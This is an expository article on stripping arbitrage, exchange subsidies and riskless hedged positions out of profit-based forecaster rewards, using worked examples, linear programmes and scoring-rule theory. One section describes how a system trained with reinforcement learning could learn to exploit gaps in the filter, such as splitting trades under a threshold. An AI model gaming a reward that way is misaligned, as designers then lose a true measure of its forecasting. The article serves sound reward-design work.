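# Filtering arbitrage, subsidy income and riskless positions out of forecaster rewards

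## Why a forecaster's profit can include money that no forecast earned

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as elections, football matches or interest rate decisions. A contract pays a fixed sum if its event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a trader who thinks an event is more likely than the price implies can buy the contract and expect a profit. Because good forecasts can earn money this way, designers of contests, benchmarks and training environments for artificial intelligence have started to use trading profit as a measure of forecasting ability. But people can also make money on an exchange without having any opinion about the event, and a sponsor who rewards forecasters for profit rewards that money too.

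### Contracts, complete sets and the order book

A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and $0 otherwise; a No share does the reverse. Someone who buys Yes at 60 cents breaks even on average if the event has a 60% chance, so traders read the price as a probability, though only a rough one. Polymarket, a large exchange that settles trades on a blockchain, normally displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer to sell. If those are 34 and 40 cents for Yes, it shows 37%, even though nobody can trade at 37 cents right then.

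One Yes share and one No share together pay exactly a dollar whatever happens. They are the simplest complete set, which is one share of every outcome in a list where exactly one must occur. Polymarket lets anyone split a dollar into a Yes and a No, or merge the pair back into a dollar. It also creates a pair when two buyers' bids add up to a dollar. If one buyer bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No, the exchange takes the money and issues each of them a share. A trader who can assemble a complete set for less than a dollar earns the difference without risk. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, state this for K outcomes with prices q₁ to q_K. When the prices sum to less than one, buying a share of each yields a profit of 1 − Σq in every outcome.

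Most trading now goes through an order book, the list of all waiting offers to buy and sell. A maker posts an order that waits in the book, and a taker trades at once against a waiting order. Exchanges want full books, so they tend to favour makers. Under the rules of Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*, which are due to change on 20 November 2026, a taker in most markets pays a fee of shares × rate × p × (1 − p), where p is the price and the rate ranges from 0.04 to 0.07 depending on the category. Makers pay no fee and receive 15% to 25% of the takers' fees.

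An older design, the automated market maker, replaces the order book with a formula that quotes a price and moves it after each purchase. Gu and colleagues restate the classical result that a trader in such a market does best by pushing the price to their own forecast, and that the expected profit then equals the improvement in accuracy over the old price. Order books lack this exact link between profit and accuracy. Exchanges gave up the older design for practical reasons, mainly because somebody must subsidise every market in advance.

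Settlement comes last, when the exchange records the outcome and pays the holders. A Polymarket yes/no market can settle at a split payout, with part of the dollar going to each side. Trades can also fail between matching and settlement. *Ghost-Filled Orders* (2026) describes how a trader can change a balance or a permission in that interval, so that an order that looked matched never completes. Anyone who relies on two trades cancelling out can be left with an ordinary bet if one trade, or "leg", fails. Many gains that look riskless are only nearly riskless for reasons like these.

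### Why designers reward profit

An alternative to rewarding profit is to ask the forecaster for a probability and score it. The usual formula is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the forecaster believes the chance is b, their expected score is (p − b)² + b(1 − b). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest at p = b, so they expect the best score when they report what they believe. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with the negative Brier score as its reward. This kind of reinforcement learning has the model make many attempts and adjusts it towards the ones that scored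 well. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same reward.

A forecaster can get a good Brier score by copying the market price. On busy markets, there may be little to gain from doing anything else. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, puts the attainable improvement over a well-calibrated market price at about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points. Measuring profit instead removes the reward for copying, because a trader who merely agrees with the price earns nothing from buying at it. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models real money to trade and ranked them by account value, on the premise that "profitable trading requires accurate prediction". They also concede that buying a contract at 20 cents and being right is much stronger evidence of skill than buying one at 99 cents, which is almost no evidence at all.

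The best mathematical case for profit comes from repeated betting. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, built a training environment around one season of English football, where the reward after each matchday is log(W_after / W_before), the change in the logarithm of the agent's wealth. If the odds imply probabilities q, the agent bets in proportion to its own probabilities p, and the truth is p*, then expected growth per bet is

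D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p),

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the second distribution lies from the first. Wealth grows exactly when the agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's.

That derivation assumes that the odds form a proper probability distribution and that bets are the only source of money. In *KellyBench*, bets are the only source of money, but the odds include a bookmakers' margin of about 5.3%, so they don't form a proper distribution. This is harmless because an agent that backed every result in proportion would lose money. A live exchange doesn't guarantee either condition.

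Who chooses the trades also matters, because a forecaster can seek out subsidies only if it runs the account itself. Turtel and colleagues computed their model's profit by a fixed rule, one share per question on whichever side the stated probability favoured. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) likewise converts forecasts into returns with a unit budget for each market. Under such rules the model supplies only probabilities, so it cannot pick trades for their subsidies.

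Profit can fail to track accuracy even without riskless income, and this is a separate problem. Gu and colleagues give the case of a forecaster who says 90% when the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%. The market is far more accurate, yet a Yes share bought at 50 cents earns 10 cents on average. In their decomposition, the expected profit on a bet sized by the Brier score is the accuracy gap plus a term for the distance between forecast and price, minus the cost of moving the price. Here the gap is −0.16 and the distance term is +0.32, so the expected profit is 0.16 before that cost. The forecaster was overconfident but on the right side of the market, and would have lost money on the wrong side. Whether to pay for such poor calibration is a real question, but the profit still came from a forecast.

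### One account, five gains

Consider an invented account that opens the month with $10,000. All amounts are before fees.

| Gain | What the trader did | Profit | Needed a view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | Bought 200 Yes shares at 40 cents on a bill passing; it passed | $120 | Yes |
| Complete set | Bought 1,000 sets of home win, draw and away win for 95 cents each | $50 | No |
| Gap between platforms | Bought 1,000 Yes at 46 cents on one exchange and 1,000 No at 50 cents on another | $40 | No |
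| Quoting subsidy | Posted buy and sell orders that nobody took | $60 | No |
| Hedged bundle | Split $6,000 into Yes/No pairs and collected a holding payment | $20 | No |
| Total | | $290 | $120 of it |

The first $120 came from the trader's forecast that the bill had a 60% chance. The $50 from the football match required no forecast, because the three shares cost 41, 33 and 21 cents, or 95 cents together, and one of them had to pay a dollar. At Polymarket's sports rate, a taker would owe about $31 of that $50 in fees. The third gain works the same way across two exchanges, but only if both settle the question identically, which they don't always do.

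The fourth and fifth sources are payments from the exchange. Polymarket pays people for keeping orders in the book near the midpoint. An order s cents away, in a market that allows at most v cents, scores in proportion to ((v − s)/v)² per share. With a three-cent limit, a quote one cent away scores four times as much per share as a quote two cents away. The exchange samples the book every minute and divides the day's pool in proportion to score, so an order can earn a share without ever trading. Polymarket budgeted over $5 million for these rewards for April 2026 in sports and esports alone. A separate programme pays 4% a year, a rate Polymarket can change, on holdings in eligible markets. A Yes/No pair is always worth a dollar, so $6,000 of pairs collects about $20 in a month with nothing at stake on the event.

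So $170 of the $290, or 59%, is outcome-independent income, which the account receives whatever happens. If the bill had failed, the trader would have lost $80 on the forecast and still finished $90 ahead. A ranking by profit also puts a trader who made only the last four gains ($170) above one who made only the forecast ($120). The 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, against 0.36 for the market price of 40 cents, and the other four activities don't affect either score.

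The $120 also includes luck. If the true chance was 60%, the bet's expected profit was $40 and the other $80 was luck. Removing outcome-independent income does not remove this luck. Accounting for it requires statistical tests over many bets.

### What a filter does, and how it errs

A filter is a rule that excludes, deducts or caps part of a forecaster's profit before it counts as reward. Applied to the account above, an ideal filter would leave $120. The rest is removed because it is poor evidence of forecasting, not because the trader did anything wrong. A trader who buys a 95-cent complete set breaks no rule and helps bring the prices back into line.

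The filter needs four kinds of record. Trades, with their times, show the purchase of a complete set. Holdings show the hedged bundle, and the filter needs them from both exchanges to detect positions that exploit price gaps between platforms. Prices are needed to value open positions. The payment ledger lists subsidies and holding payments, which never appear among the trades. Closing balances alone are not enough, because some positions no longer appear in them. A merge turns a complete set back into cash, and on the American exchange Kalshi, as Zhang and colleagues describe, buying the opposite side closes the position automatically. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) points out that selling Yes and buying No are economically equivalent, so a rule that looks only for paired purchases misses equivalent trades made by selling.

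Each action has a drawback. Excluding a trade or a whole market from the reward is crude if the trader also had an opinion about the football match. Deducting an amount requires getting that amount right. If a filter subtracts the full $50 but leaves the $31 of fees in the account, it charges the trader for those fees twice. A cap, which limits how much profit of some kind can count, requires the least information, but it lets small riskless gains through and trims large honest ones.

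A false positive removes profit that a forecast earned. Suppose a trader expects good news and buys 300 Yes shares at 50 cents on Monday. The news arrives, Yes climbs to 70 cents, and on Thursday the trader buys 300 No shares at 30 cents. The account now holds 300 complete sets that cost 80 cents each and pay $1, which guarantees a $60 profit. The holdings look like arbitrage, but the whole $60 came from Monday's forecast. A filter can avoid this mistake by treating two purchases as one arbitrage only if they fall within a set time of each other, called the matching window.

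A short window causes the other error, a false negative, in which the filter passes profit that no forecast earned. A trader willing to carry a little risk can wait until the window closes before buying the second leg. Missing records also cause false negatives. If the filter has records from only one of the two exchanges in the third gain, the trade appears to be just a purchase of Yes at 46 cents, which looks like a confident forecast and will turn out correct about half the time.

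### Why training magnifies the errors

When a person trades only occasionally, a filter that misses some profit no forecast earned costs the sponsor a few dollars, and a wrong deduction causes an argument. Reinforcement learning rewards a system thousands of times and shifts it towards whatever earned more reward, so exploiting a small gap in the filter can become the main thing the system learns.

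The noise in honest forecasting makes this worse. If the price is 40 cents and the true chance is 42%, buying 200 shares earns $4 on average, with a standard deviation of about $99. Some 2,400 independent bets like this must settle before the average gain is two standard errors above zero. If a filter catches 90% of the $170 in the invented account, the remaining $17 still arrives every month with no variance, which makes it a far easier signal to learn from. A log-wealth reward also favours riskless gains, because it penalises risk. On $10,000, the bet on the bill adds about 0.004 to the expected reward, even if the trader's 60% is exactly right, while the four riskless gains, unfiltered, add 0.017 for certain.

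Small details of a reward can also change what a model learns, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Turtel and colleagues found that when the algorithm divided each question's rewards by their standard deviation, a routine step, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Systems can also adjust their behaviour to fit a threshold. Grady and colleagues require at least one bet per matchday to encourage agents to put effort into modelling, but they knowingly let an agent comply by betting a penny. Similarly, a filter that ignored complete sets worth less than $50 would teach a system to buy them in $49 lots.

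*AlphaBet* adds a bonus for well-formed answers to its reward and proves that, under a stated assumption, the bonus doesn't change the best forecasting policy. A subsidy in a trading reward has no such guarantee, because the system can't back forecasts with money tied up in hedged pairs.

False positives also distort training. If the filter often mistakes a closing trade for arbitrage, the system learns to hold every position until settlement, including those it should abandon after bad news. A person can appeal against a deduction or ignore it, but a trained system learns only from the reward. The designer therefore has to estimate the filter's false positive and false negative rates before training begins, based on the behaviour that training is likely to produce. Error rates measured on ordinary human accounts will probably be too low, because few of those people were looking for gaps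 in the filter.

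## Theory: separating the riskless part of a position

Each of the five gains in the invented account came from its own trades, so they were easy to label. Real accounts can mix them, as when someone buys complete sets and also bets on one of the outcomes, using the same kind of share for both. To separate the two, a filter can start by calculating the total payout of the holdings in each possible outcome.

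### Holdings as a list of payoffs

In a contest that A, B or C must win, a Yes share in A pays (1, 0, 0), meaning a dollar if A wins and nothing if B or C does. A No share in A pays (0, 1, 1). Payoffs add entry by entry, so two Yes shares in A and one in B pay (2, 1, 0). If the smallest entry is above zero, the holder is certain to receive at least that much.

This list shows guaranteed payments that a search for matching share names would miss. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, give the example of holding a No share on A and a No share on B. Together they pay (1, 1, 2), the same as a dollar plus a Yes share in C, so a dollar is guaranteed even though the two shares are not opposites. In general, a No share on each of k outcomes pays the same as k − 1 dollars plus a Yes share in every remaining outcome.

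### Finding a guaranteed profit

A guaranteed profit exists if some combination of trades pays more than it costs in every outcome. From the loser's side, this combination is a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Finding one is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) sets it up for the probabilities that a language model states, and the same programme works for market prices. Let M_ij be 1 if contract i pays in outcome j and 0 otherwise, p_i the contract's price, and b_i the number of shares bought, with negative numbers for sales. Then:

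maximise t, subject to Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

Here t is the profit in the worst outcome. The cap on the total stake keeps the answer finite, because otherwise a trader could scale up any guaranteed profit without limit.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. In this case the dual is a search over probabilities instead of trades:

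minimise, over all probability assignments π, the largest value of |p_i − Σ_j M_ij π_j|.

The sum is the fair price of contract i if π gives the true probabilities. So the dual finds the probabilities whose fair prices come closest to the actual ones, and the remaining gap equals the largest guaranteed profit. Suppose an event costs 50 cents and its negation costs 40. Half a share of each costs 45 cents and pays 50, for a profit of 5 cents. The closest fair prices are 55 and 45 cents, each 5 cents from the actual price.

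A different cap on stakes gives a different measure of the gap. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) cites a 2015 result by De Bona and Finger that the guaranteed profit equals a weighted sum of the gaps when each bet is capped separately. With a cap of one share per contract, the example yields 5 + 5 = 10 cents.

A guaranteed profit is impossible exactly when the gap is zero, meaning that some probability assignment fits the prices. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved this in 1931 as a claim about belief, showing that odds which break the laws of probability let an opponent win for certain. Economists know the same result as the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats both versions as one theorem about a finite list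 of outcomes.

De Finetti's theorem has a geometric explanation. Each outcome can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the contracts' payoffs in that outcome. The possible fair prices are the weighted averages of these points, and they fill a solid shape with the points at its corners. If the actual prices lie inside the shape, some set of probabilities makes every trade's average payoff equal its cost, so no trade can profit in every outcome. If they lie outside, a plane separates them from the shape, and the direction perpendicular to the plane gives the quantities to buy and sell for a profit in every outcome. Nau's *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* proves the theorem with a variant of Farkas's lemma, an algebraic form of this separation argument.

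An order book has separate prices for buying and selling. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions* (2023) quotes the version of the theorem for this case: there is no arbitrage exactly when some probability distribution puts every contract's expected payoff, discounted for interest, between its bid and its ask. Suppose the asks for A, B and C are 42, 34 and 26 cents and the bids are 36, 30 and 23. Buying the set costs $1.02, and probabilities of 41%, 33% and 26% fit within all three spreads, so there is no arbitrage. But the midpoints add up to 95.5 cents, so a filter that used them would deduct a riskless profit of 4.5 cents that nobody could have earned.

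The programme also misses positions that can't lose and may gain but have no guaranteed profit. For someone who gets a Yes share for nothing, for example, t is zero. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) uses the term "weak Dutch book" for the opposite side of such a deal, which never gains and loses in at least one outcome. In finance, the free share is an arbitrage, but de Finetti's condition permits it. A filter based only on guaranteed profit therefore leaves such positions in the reward.

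### Deducting the riskless part

The riskless part of a position is the smallest payoff the holdings give in any outcome, minus the cost of the shares that guarantee it. Suppose a trader buys 100 shares each of A, B and C at 30, 35 and 30 cents, then 50 more shares of A at 30 cents, for a total of $110.

| | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of all holdings | $150 | $100 | $100 |
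| Profit before the filter | +$40 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Riskless part | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Reward | +$35 | −$15 | −$15 |

The position pays at least $100. The 100 complete sets that guarantee this payoff cost $95, so the filter removes the $5 riskless profit. The rest of the trader's profit or loss comes from the 50 shares of A bought at 30 cents, the only purchase that required a forecast.

The account as a whole has no guaranteed profit, since it loses $10 if B or C wins. A filter based only on the account's worst result would deduct nothing, so traders could protect their arbitrage income from the filter by adding a bet. To prevent this, the definition starts with the smallest payoff and then takes the cost of the part of the position that guarantees it.

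The cost is obvious here because every A share had the same price. If the last 50 had cost 40 cents each, the filter would need a rule for deciding which 100 A shares belong to the complete sets:

| A shares counted in the sets | Cost of the sets | Removed | Reward if A wins | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest 100 (first-in-first-out) | $95.00 | $5.00 | +$30.00 | −$20.00 |
| Two-thirds of each purchase | $98.33 | $1.67 | +$33.33 | −$16.67 |
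| Newest 100 (last-in-first-out) | $100.00 | $0.00 | +$35.00 | −$15.00 |

The trader's actual profit is the same in every row, but the reward varies by $5. When a purchase is larger than the arbitrage requires, Gebele and colleagues allocate its cost proportionally, as in the middle row.

Sometimes there are two ways to separate the same guaranteed dollar from a position. Suppose a trader holds one share each of A, B and C, bought at the original prices, plus a No share on A that cost 68 cents. The position pays $1 if A happens and $2 if B or C happens. The guaranteed dollar could come from the Yes and No shares on A, which cost 98 cents together, or from the shares of A, B and C, which cost 95 cents. The remaining holdings are a bet against A in both cases, but the filter removes 2 cents of profit in the first and 5 cents in the second. Traders will argue for removing 2 cents, so the designer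 should choose the method before anyone trades.

When a trader holds No shares on A and B, neither share is riskless by itself. If the two cost $1.18 together, the trader may have paid $1 for a guaranteed $1 and 18 cents for a bet on C. But if others are bidding 22 cents for C, anyone holding the pair could sell C at that price and keep 4 cents without risk. Those 4 cents could reasonably be counted as riskless, but calculating them requires the price of C, which never appears in the trader's own records.

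Interest matters less for a reward than it does in finance, because earning it isn't evidence of forecasting. A 95-cent set that settles in a year earns about 5.3%. The filter can remove the full 5 cents, even though the trader might have earned as much from a bank and an economist might therefore say there is no arbitrage.

### Why final holdings are not enough

A forecaster who buys Yes and later, after good news, buys No ends up with complete sets, as in the earlier example of a false positive. Suppose the Yes share cost 40 cents and the No share 30, which locks in a profit of 30 cents. Another trader who finds both shares on offer at those prices in the same minute and buys them has the same holdings, costs and profit. Those figures therefore can't be used to tell the two traders apart, even though only the first needed a forecast and took a risk on it. The first trader could also have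 made the same profit by selling the Yes share for 70 cents, which few people would mistake for arbitrage.

The difference is what each trader could have known at the time. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (2026), a computer-checked proof, includes a version of the theorem in which information arrives over time. In that version, prices allow no arbitrage when some set of probabilities makes today's price equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices. Suppose Yes costs 40 cents today and will cost either 70 or 10 tomorrow, with equal chances, so the average is 40. Someone who buys Yes today and plans to buy No tomorrow is making an ordinary bet with the first purchase. They gain 30 cents if the price of Yes rises, but lose 30 if it falls, because No then costs 90.

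Deducting the locked gain as if it were arbitrage can badly distort the reward. If the filter removes locked gains but not locked losses, a trader who correctly anticipates the news 80% of the time makes an average of 18 cents per pair but receives an average reward of −6 cents. If the filter removes both, closed positions don't affect the reward.

A better test uses the prices on offer at the time of each trade. On the first day, Yes costs 40 cents and No about 60. After the news, they cost 70 and 30. Each pair adds up to a dollar, so the linear programme finds no guaranteed profit on either day. For the second trader, it immediately finds a guaranteed profit of 30 cents.

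When an account contains both a forecast and an arbitrage, the measured arbitrage profit depends on which shares are paired. Suppose a trader buys 100 Yes shares at 40 cents on Monday. On Thursday, Yes costs 70 cents and No costs 27, and the trader buys 100 of each for $97. The arbitrage is worth $3. A first-in-first-out rule pairs the No shares with Monday's Yes shares and gives a locked gain of $33, of which $30 came from the forecast. A last-in-first-out rule pairs them with Thursday's Yes shares and correctly gives $3. Adding a matching window, such as the roughly ten seconds that Gebele and colleagues allow, doesn't fix the first-in-first-out rule. It still selects Monday's shares, rejects the match because they are too old, and leaves the $3 in the trader's reward.

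But last-in-first-out is easy to exploit. Suppose a trader buys 100 Yes shares at 45 cents when No costs 52, buys another 100 Yes shares at 49 as the price rises, and then buys 100 No shares at 52. The rule pairs the No shares with the 49-cent Yes shares, at $1.01 per pair, and removes nothing. First-in-first-out would pair them with the 45-cent shares, at 97 cents per pair, and remove the $3 of riskless profit.

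The filter can avoid the problem by revaluing existing shares just before each new trade and crediting the change to forecasting. In the Monday example, the old Yes shares rise from 40 to 70 cents, so the forecast earns $30. The complete sets then cost 97 cents each whichever Yes shares the filter uses. This method needs a price that the trader can't easily move. In the second example, the trader's own buying may have raised the price from 45 to 49 cents, and revaluation would count that increase as forecasting profit.

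Trades on different days can also form an arbitrage. If a pricing formula quotes 40 cents today and will quote at least 50 tomorrow whatever the news, buying now and selling tomorrow is riskless. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) studies the general case, where a procedure's current valuation differs from the valuation it expects to have after updating. The largest share of initial wealth that someone can extract for certain is D/(1 + D), where D is the total variation distance between the two predictive distributions (the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event). A distance of 0.10 allows a sure loss of about 9%. A short matching window would miss this kind of arbitrage, which is most likely when the other side of the trade is a formula or a trained model.

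### An exact split for automated market makers

An automated market maker based on a scoring rule avoids the cost attribution problem. Under the quadratic rule, a trader who moves a price from p to q eventually receives the improvement in the Brier score, (y − p)² − (y − q)², where y is again the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose an operator runs separate markets for an event and its negation, with prices of 0.50 and 0.40. A trader with no opinion can move them to 0.55 and 0.45:

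| Trade | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Event, 0.50 to 0.55 | +0.0475 | −0.0525 |
| Negation, 0.40 to 0.45 | −0.0425 | +0.0575 |
| Total | +0.005 | +0.005 |

The new prices are the projection of the old ones, meaning the nearest prices that are consistent with each other. Each proper scoring rule has its own measure of nearness, called a Bregman divergence. For the quadratic rule, this is the sum of squared differences, here 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The guaranteed profit is also 0.005.

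In *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012) restate a theorem of Abernethy and colleagues that a trader can always guarantee a profit of at least the divergence between the current prices and their projection. In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) prove that no trader can guarantee more.

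Both halves follow from results in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007). Let x be the current prices, v the list of ones and zeros that records what happened, and d(v, x) the divergence between them. The paper shows that the penalty for a forecast x is d(v, x) plus a term that depends only on the outcome. That term cancels when a trader moves the prices from x to q, so the trader's profit is d(v, x) − d(v, q).

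They also use the generalised Pythagorean inequality. If π is the projection of x onto the set of consistent prices, then for every y in that set,

d(y, x) ≥ d(y, π) + d(π, x).

Each possible outcome v belongs to the set, because certainty about a possible outcome is consistent. Substituting v for y and rearranging gives

d(v, x) − d(v, π) ≥ d(π, x).

The left side is the profit from moving the prices to π, so that move earns at least d(π, x) in every outcome. π is also an average of the possible outcomes under some set of probabilities. Under those probabilities, the expected profit from moving to any q is d(π, x) − d(π, q), which is at most d(π, x). So no move can guarantee more than d(π, x).

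Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 70% chance and moves the prices from 0.50 and 0.40 straight to 0.70 and 0.30. The profit is 0.23 if the event happens and −0.37 if it doesn't. Removing 0.005 leaves 0.225 or −0.375, which is what the forecaster would have earned by starting from 0.55 and 0.45. Only the starting and final prices matter, so the filter needs no rule about which shares the forecaster traded first. If a forecaster closes a position after news and the prices are consistent at that moment, the filter removes nothing.

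Consecutive trades by the same person need to count as one move. Otherwise, the forecaster can lose some legitimate profit. If a forecaster starts with prices of 0.55 and 0.45, raises the first to 0.70 and then lowers the second to 0.30, the prices add up to 1.15 between the two trades. A filter that looked at the second trade alone would deduct 0.01125 for correcting an inconsistency that the forecaster had just created.

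The split also affects people who never noticed an inconsistency. Suppose someone believes the event has a 60% chance and moves only its price, from 0.50 to 0.60. Their expected profit is 0.01, and the filter removes half of it. Someone with no opinion could have collected the same 0.005, so that half is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

The guaranteed profit depends on the market maker's formula. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how inconsistent a model's forecasts are by treating them as the prices of a logarithmic market maker. At prices of 0.50 and 0.40, the logarithmic formula gives a guaranteed profit of about 0.010, twice the profit under the quadratic formula, although the projected prices are almost the same.

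In some markets, a trader without an opinion can earn more than the minimum guaranteed profit. Dudík and colleagues describe two contracts on Intrade, an Irish exchange, during the 2012 Republican primaries: one on Mitt Romney winning Iowa and one on him winning the first five primaries, including Iowa. The exchange ran them separately, so the price of the sweep could exceed the price of the Iowa win. Suppose a quadratic market maker had priced the sweep at 0.60 and Iowa at 0.40. The projection is 0.50 for each, with a divergence of 0.02. A trader who moves the prices there earns 0.02 if Romney sweeps or loses Iowa, but 0.22 if he wins Iowa and loses a later primary.

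A filter that removes only 0.02 leaves the other 0.20 in the reward, which, like the free Yes share, is a possible gain with no risk of loss. The designer can instead wait for the outcome and deduct d(v, x) − d(v, π), the full profit from moving to the projection. The forecaster keeps d(v, π) − d(v, q), the profit from improving on consistent prices. Since the deduction doesn't depend on q, a forecaster who trades still does best by moving the prices to their own beliefs.

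### What the split assumes

The filter needs correct information about how the contracts relate to each other. If A, B and C aren't the only possible winners, the "complete sets" in the earlier example can pay nothing, and the filter would deduct a $5 gain from someone who had lost their whole stake. Finding the relations can be hard even when the contracts are clear. Dudík and colleagues point out that deciding whether two complicated contracts can both pay is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their market maker checks only a selected list of constraints and may leave some arbitrage opportunities open.

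Kroer and colleagues tried to compute the full projection for a 2010 college basketball tournament with 2⁶³ possible outcomes. Each attempt was limited to 30 minutes, and none succeeded until 45 of the 63 games had finished. A filter can run after trading ends, so it has more time than a market maker, but for a large enough set of contracts it may also need to use a partial list.

Arbitrage can be worth paying for because it corrects inconsistent prices. In the same experiment, once the projections succeeded, they improved the accuracy of the market's prices by a median of 38% compared with the partial method. Kroer and colleagues want their market to attract traders who bring "information rather than computation", but a sponsor who values both can pay for them separately.

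With fees, divergence no longer exactly equals profit. If the fee for moving the prices to their projection exceeds the gain, nobody can earn the amount that the filter deducts. A shortage of cash can have a similar effect. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) considers traders who may make only trades whose largest possible loss is within their budget. This rule allows a riskless bundle if the trader can buy it in one step, but if an exchange requires full payment for each leg, the trader may not have enough cash. Someone who moved the prices only halfway, to 0.525 and 0.425, would earn 0.00375 for certain, so a deduction of 0.005 would be too large.

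Finally, the split assumes that one market maker sets all the prices. In an order book, the cost of a trade depends on how many shares other people have offered at each price, so there is no single formula to project. The filter can still run the linear programme by treating each offer as a separate contract with a limited quantity, but to calculate the deduction it must go back to the trader's purchases and identify which ones belong together.

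## Theory: reward rules that guarantee a gain to someone with no opinion

A sponsor who pays people for stated probabilities instead of running a market doesn't have to match purchases, because forecasters have no complete sets to buy. The payment formula can still guarantee income whatever the outcome. Suppose the sponsor pays s = 1 − (p − y)² dollars per question, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better. Someone who says 50% every time collects 75 cents per question. Subtracting 75 cents from every payment removes this income without changing anyone's best report.

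Even with that correction, if everyone knows that an event has a 5% chance, anyone who repeats the figure earns about 20 cents on average. Sponsors therefore like to pay forecasters for doing better than the others. Some of these rules guarantee a profit to a person with no opinion.

### Paying forecasters for beating the pool

Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (2008), proposed weighted-score wagering. Each person submits a probability and a wager, which is the most they are willing to lose. After the outcome, person i receives

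w_i × (s_i − S),

where w_i is the wager, s_i is the person's score, and S is the average score of everyone in the pool, weighted by wagers. The payouts add up to zero, so the sponsor needs no money. With W for the total of all wagers, the same formula can also be written as

w_i × (W − w_i)/W × (s_i − average score of the others).

Nothing except s_i depends on the person's own report, so with a proper scoring rule honesty is still the best policy.

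Suppose three people wager $1 each. Two have opinions and report 0.2 and 0.8. The third has none and reports 0.5. If the event happens, the scores are 0.36, 0.96 and 0.75, with an average of 0.69. If it doesn't, the first two scores swap and the average is still 0.69, so the third person gains 6 cents either way.

The gain comes from the disagreement between the other two. If their reports have mean m and variance V, their average squared error is (m − y)² + V. Someone who reports m has a squared error of (m − y)², which is smaller by V in every outcome. Here V is 0.09, and the factor (W − w_i)/W is 2/3, which gives 0.06.

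Chen, Devanur and colleagues pointed out this exploit in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (2014) and observed that a range of reports guarantees a profit. In the example, any report between about 0.417 and 0.583 works, so the third person needs only a rough idea of what the others will report. If a contest hides reports until the deadline, the gain is still nearly riskless, and a published crowd average from a similar question may be enough of a guide.

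People with opinions pay for this guaranteed gain. If four people report 0.5 rather than just one person, each of the four gains 3 cents and the other two lose a total of 12 cents, whatever the outcome. Although the average is often a good forecast, the sponsor already has the reports and can average them without paying anyone.

### Comparing each forecaster with one forecast

The weighted-score rule compares a forecaster's score with the average of the others' scores. Chen and colleagues' fix, the no-arbitrage wagering mechanism, instead combines the others' reports into one forecast and compares the forecaster's score with that forecast's score. For the quadratic score used here, the combined forecast is the weighted mean of the others' reports.

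Nobody can then guarantee a profit. If a report p scored higher than the combined forecast q in every outcome, someone who believed q would expect a higher score from reporting p than q, and a proper scoring rule doesn't allow that.

With the same scaling as before, the two rules pay these amounts per dollar wagered:

| Report | Weighted-score, event happens | Weighted-score, event doesn't happen | No-arbitrage, event happens | No-arbitrage, event doesn't happen |
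|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.33 | +0.27 | −0.345 | +0.255 |
| 0.8 | +0.27 | −0.33 | +0.255 | −0.345 |
| 0.5 | +0.06 | +0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The third person's gain falls to zero. For the quadratic score, the new rule is the old one minus a deduction of w_i × (W − w_i)/W × V, where V is the variance of the other people's reports. Like the deduction for automated market makers, this one doesn't depend on the forecaster's own report. If the third person believed the event had a 70% chance and said so, they would expect 8.7 cents under the old rule and 2.7 cents under the new one, a difference equal to the 6 cents that anybody could have gained under the old rule.

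### What the repair gives up

In 2008, Lambert and colleagues proved that weighted-score wagering, with one adjustable parameter, is the only mechanism with all the properties they wanted. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar uniqueness result for the quadratic version. Chen and colleagues found the exploit throughout the weighted-score family, so any rule without it must lack at least one of the properties required in 2008. Their own rule doesn't balance the budget exactly, so the organiser keeps 9 cents in the example. Both the original design and the repair assume that people don't revise their beliefs after seeing what others report.

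It also gives up "normality", the property that a forecaster expects to earn less when a rival's report improves. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance. One rival says 100% and wagers $1, another says 0% and wagers $2, and their combined forecast is 33%. If the first rival switches to 50%, the combined forecast drops to 17%. The forecaster now expects to earn more because the combined forecast is further from 50%, even though the first rival now agrees with the forecaster.

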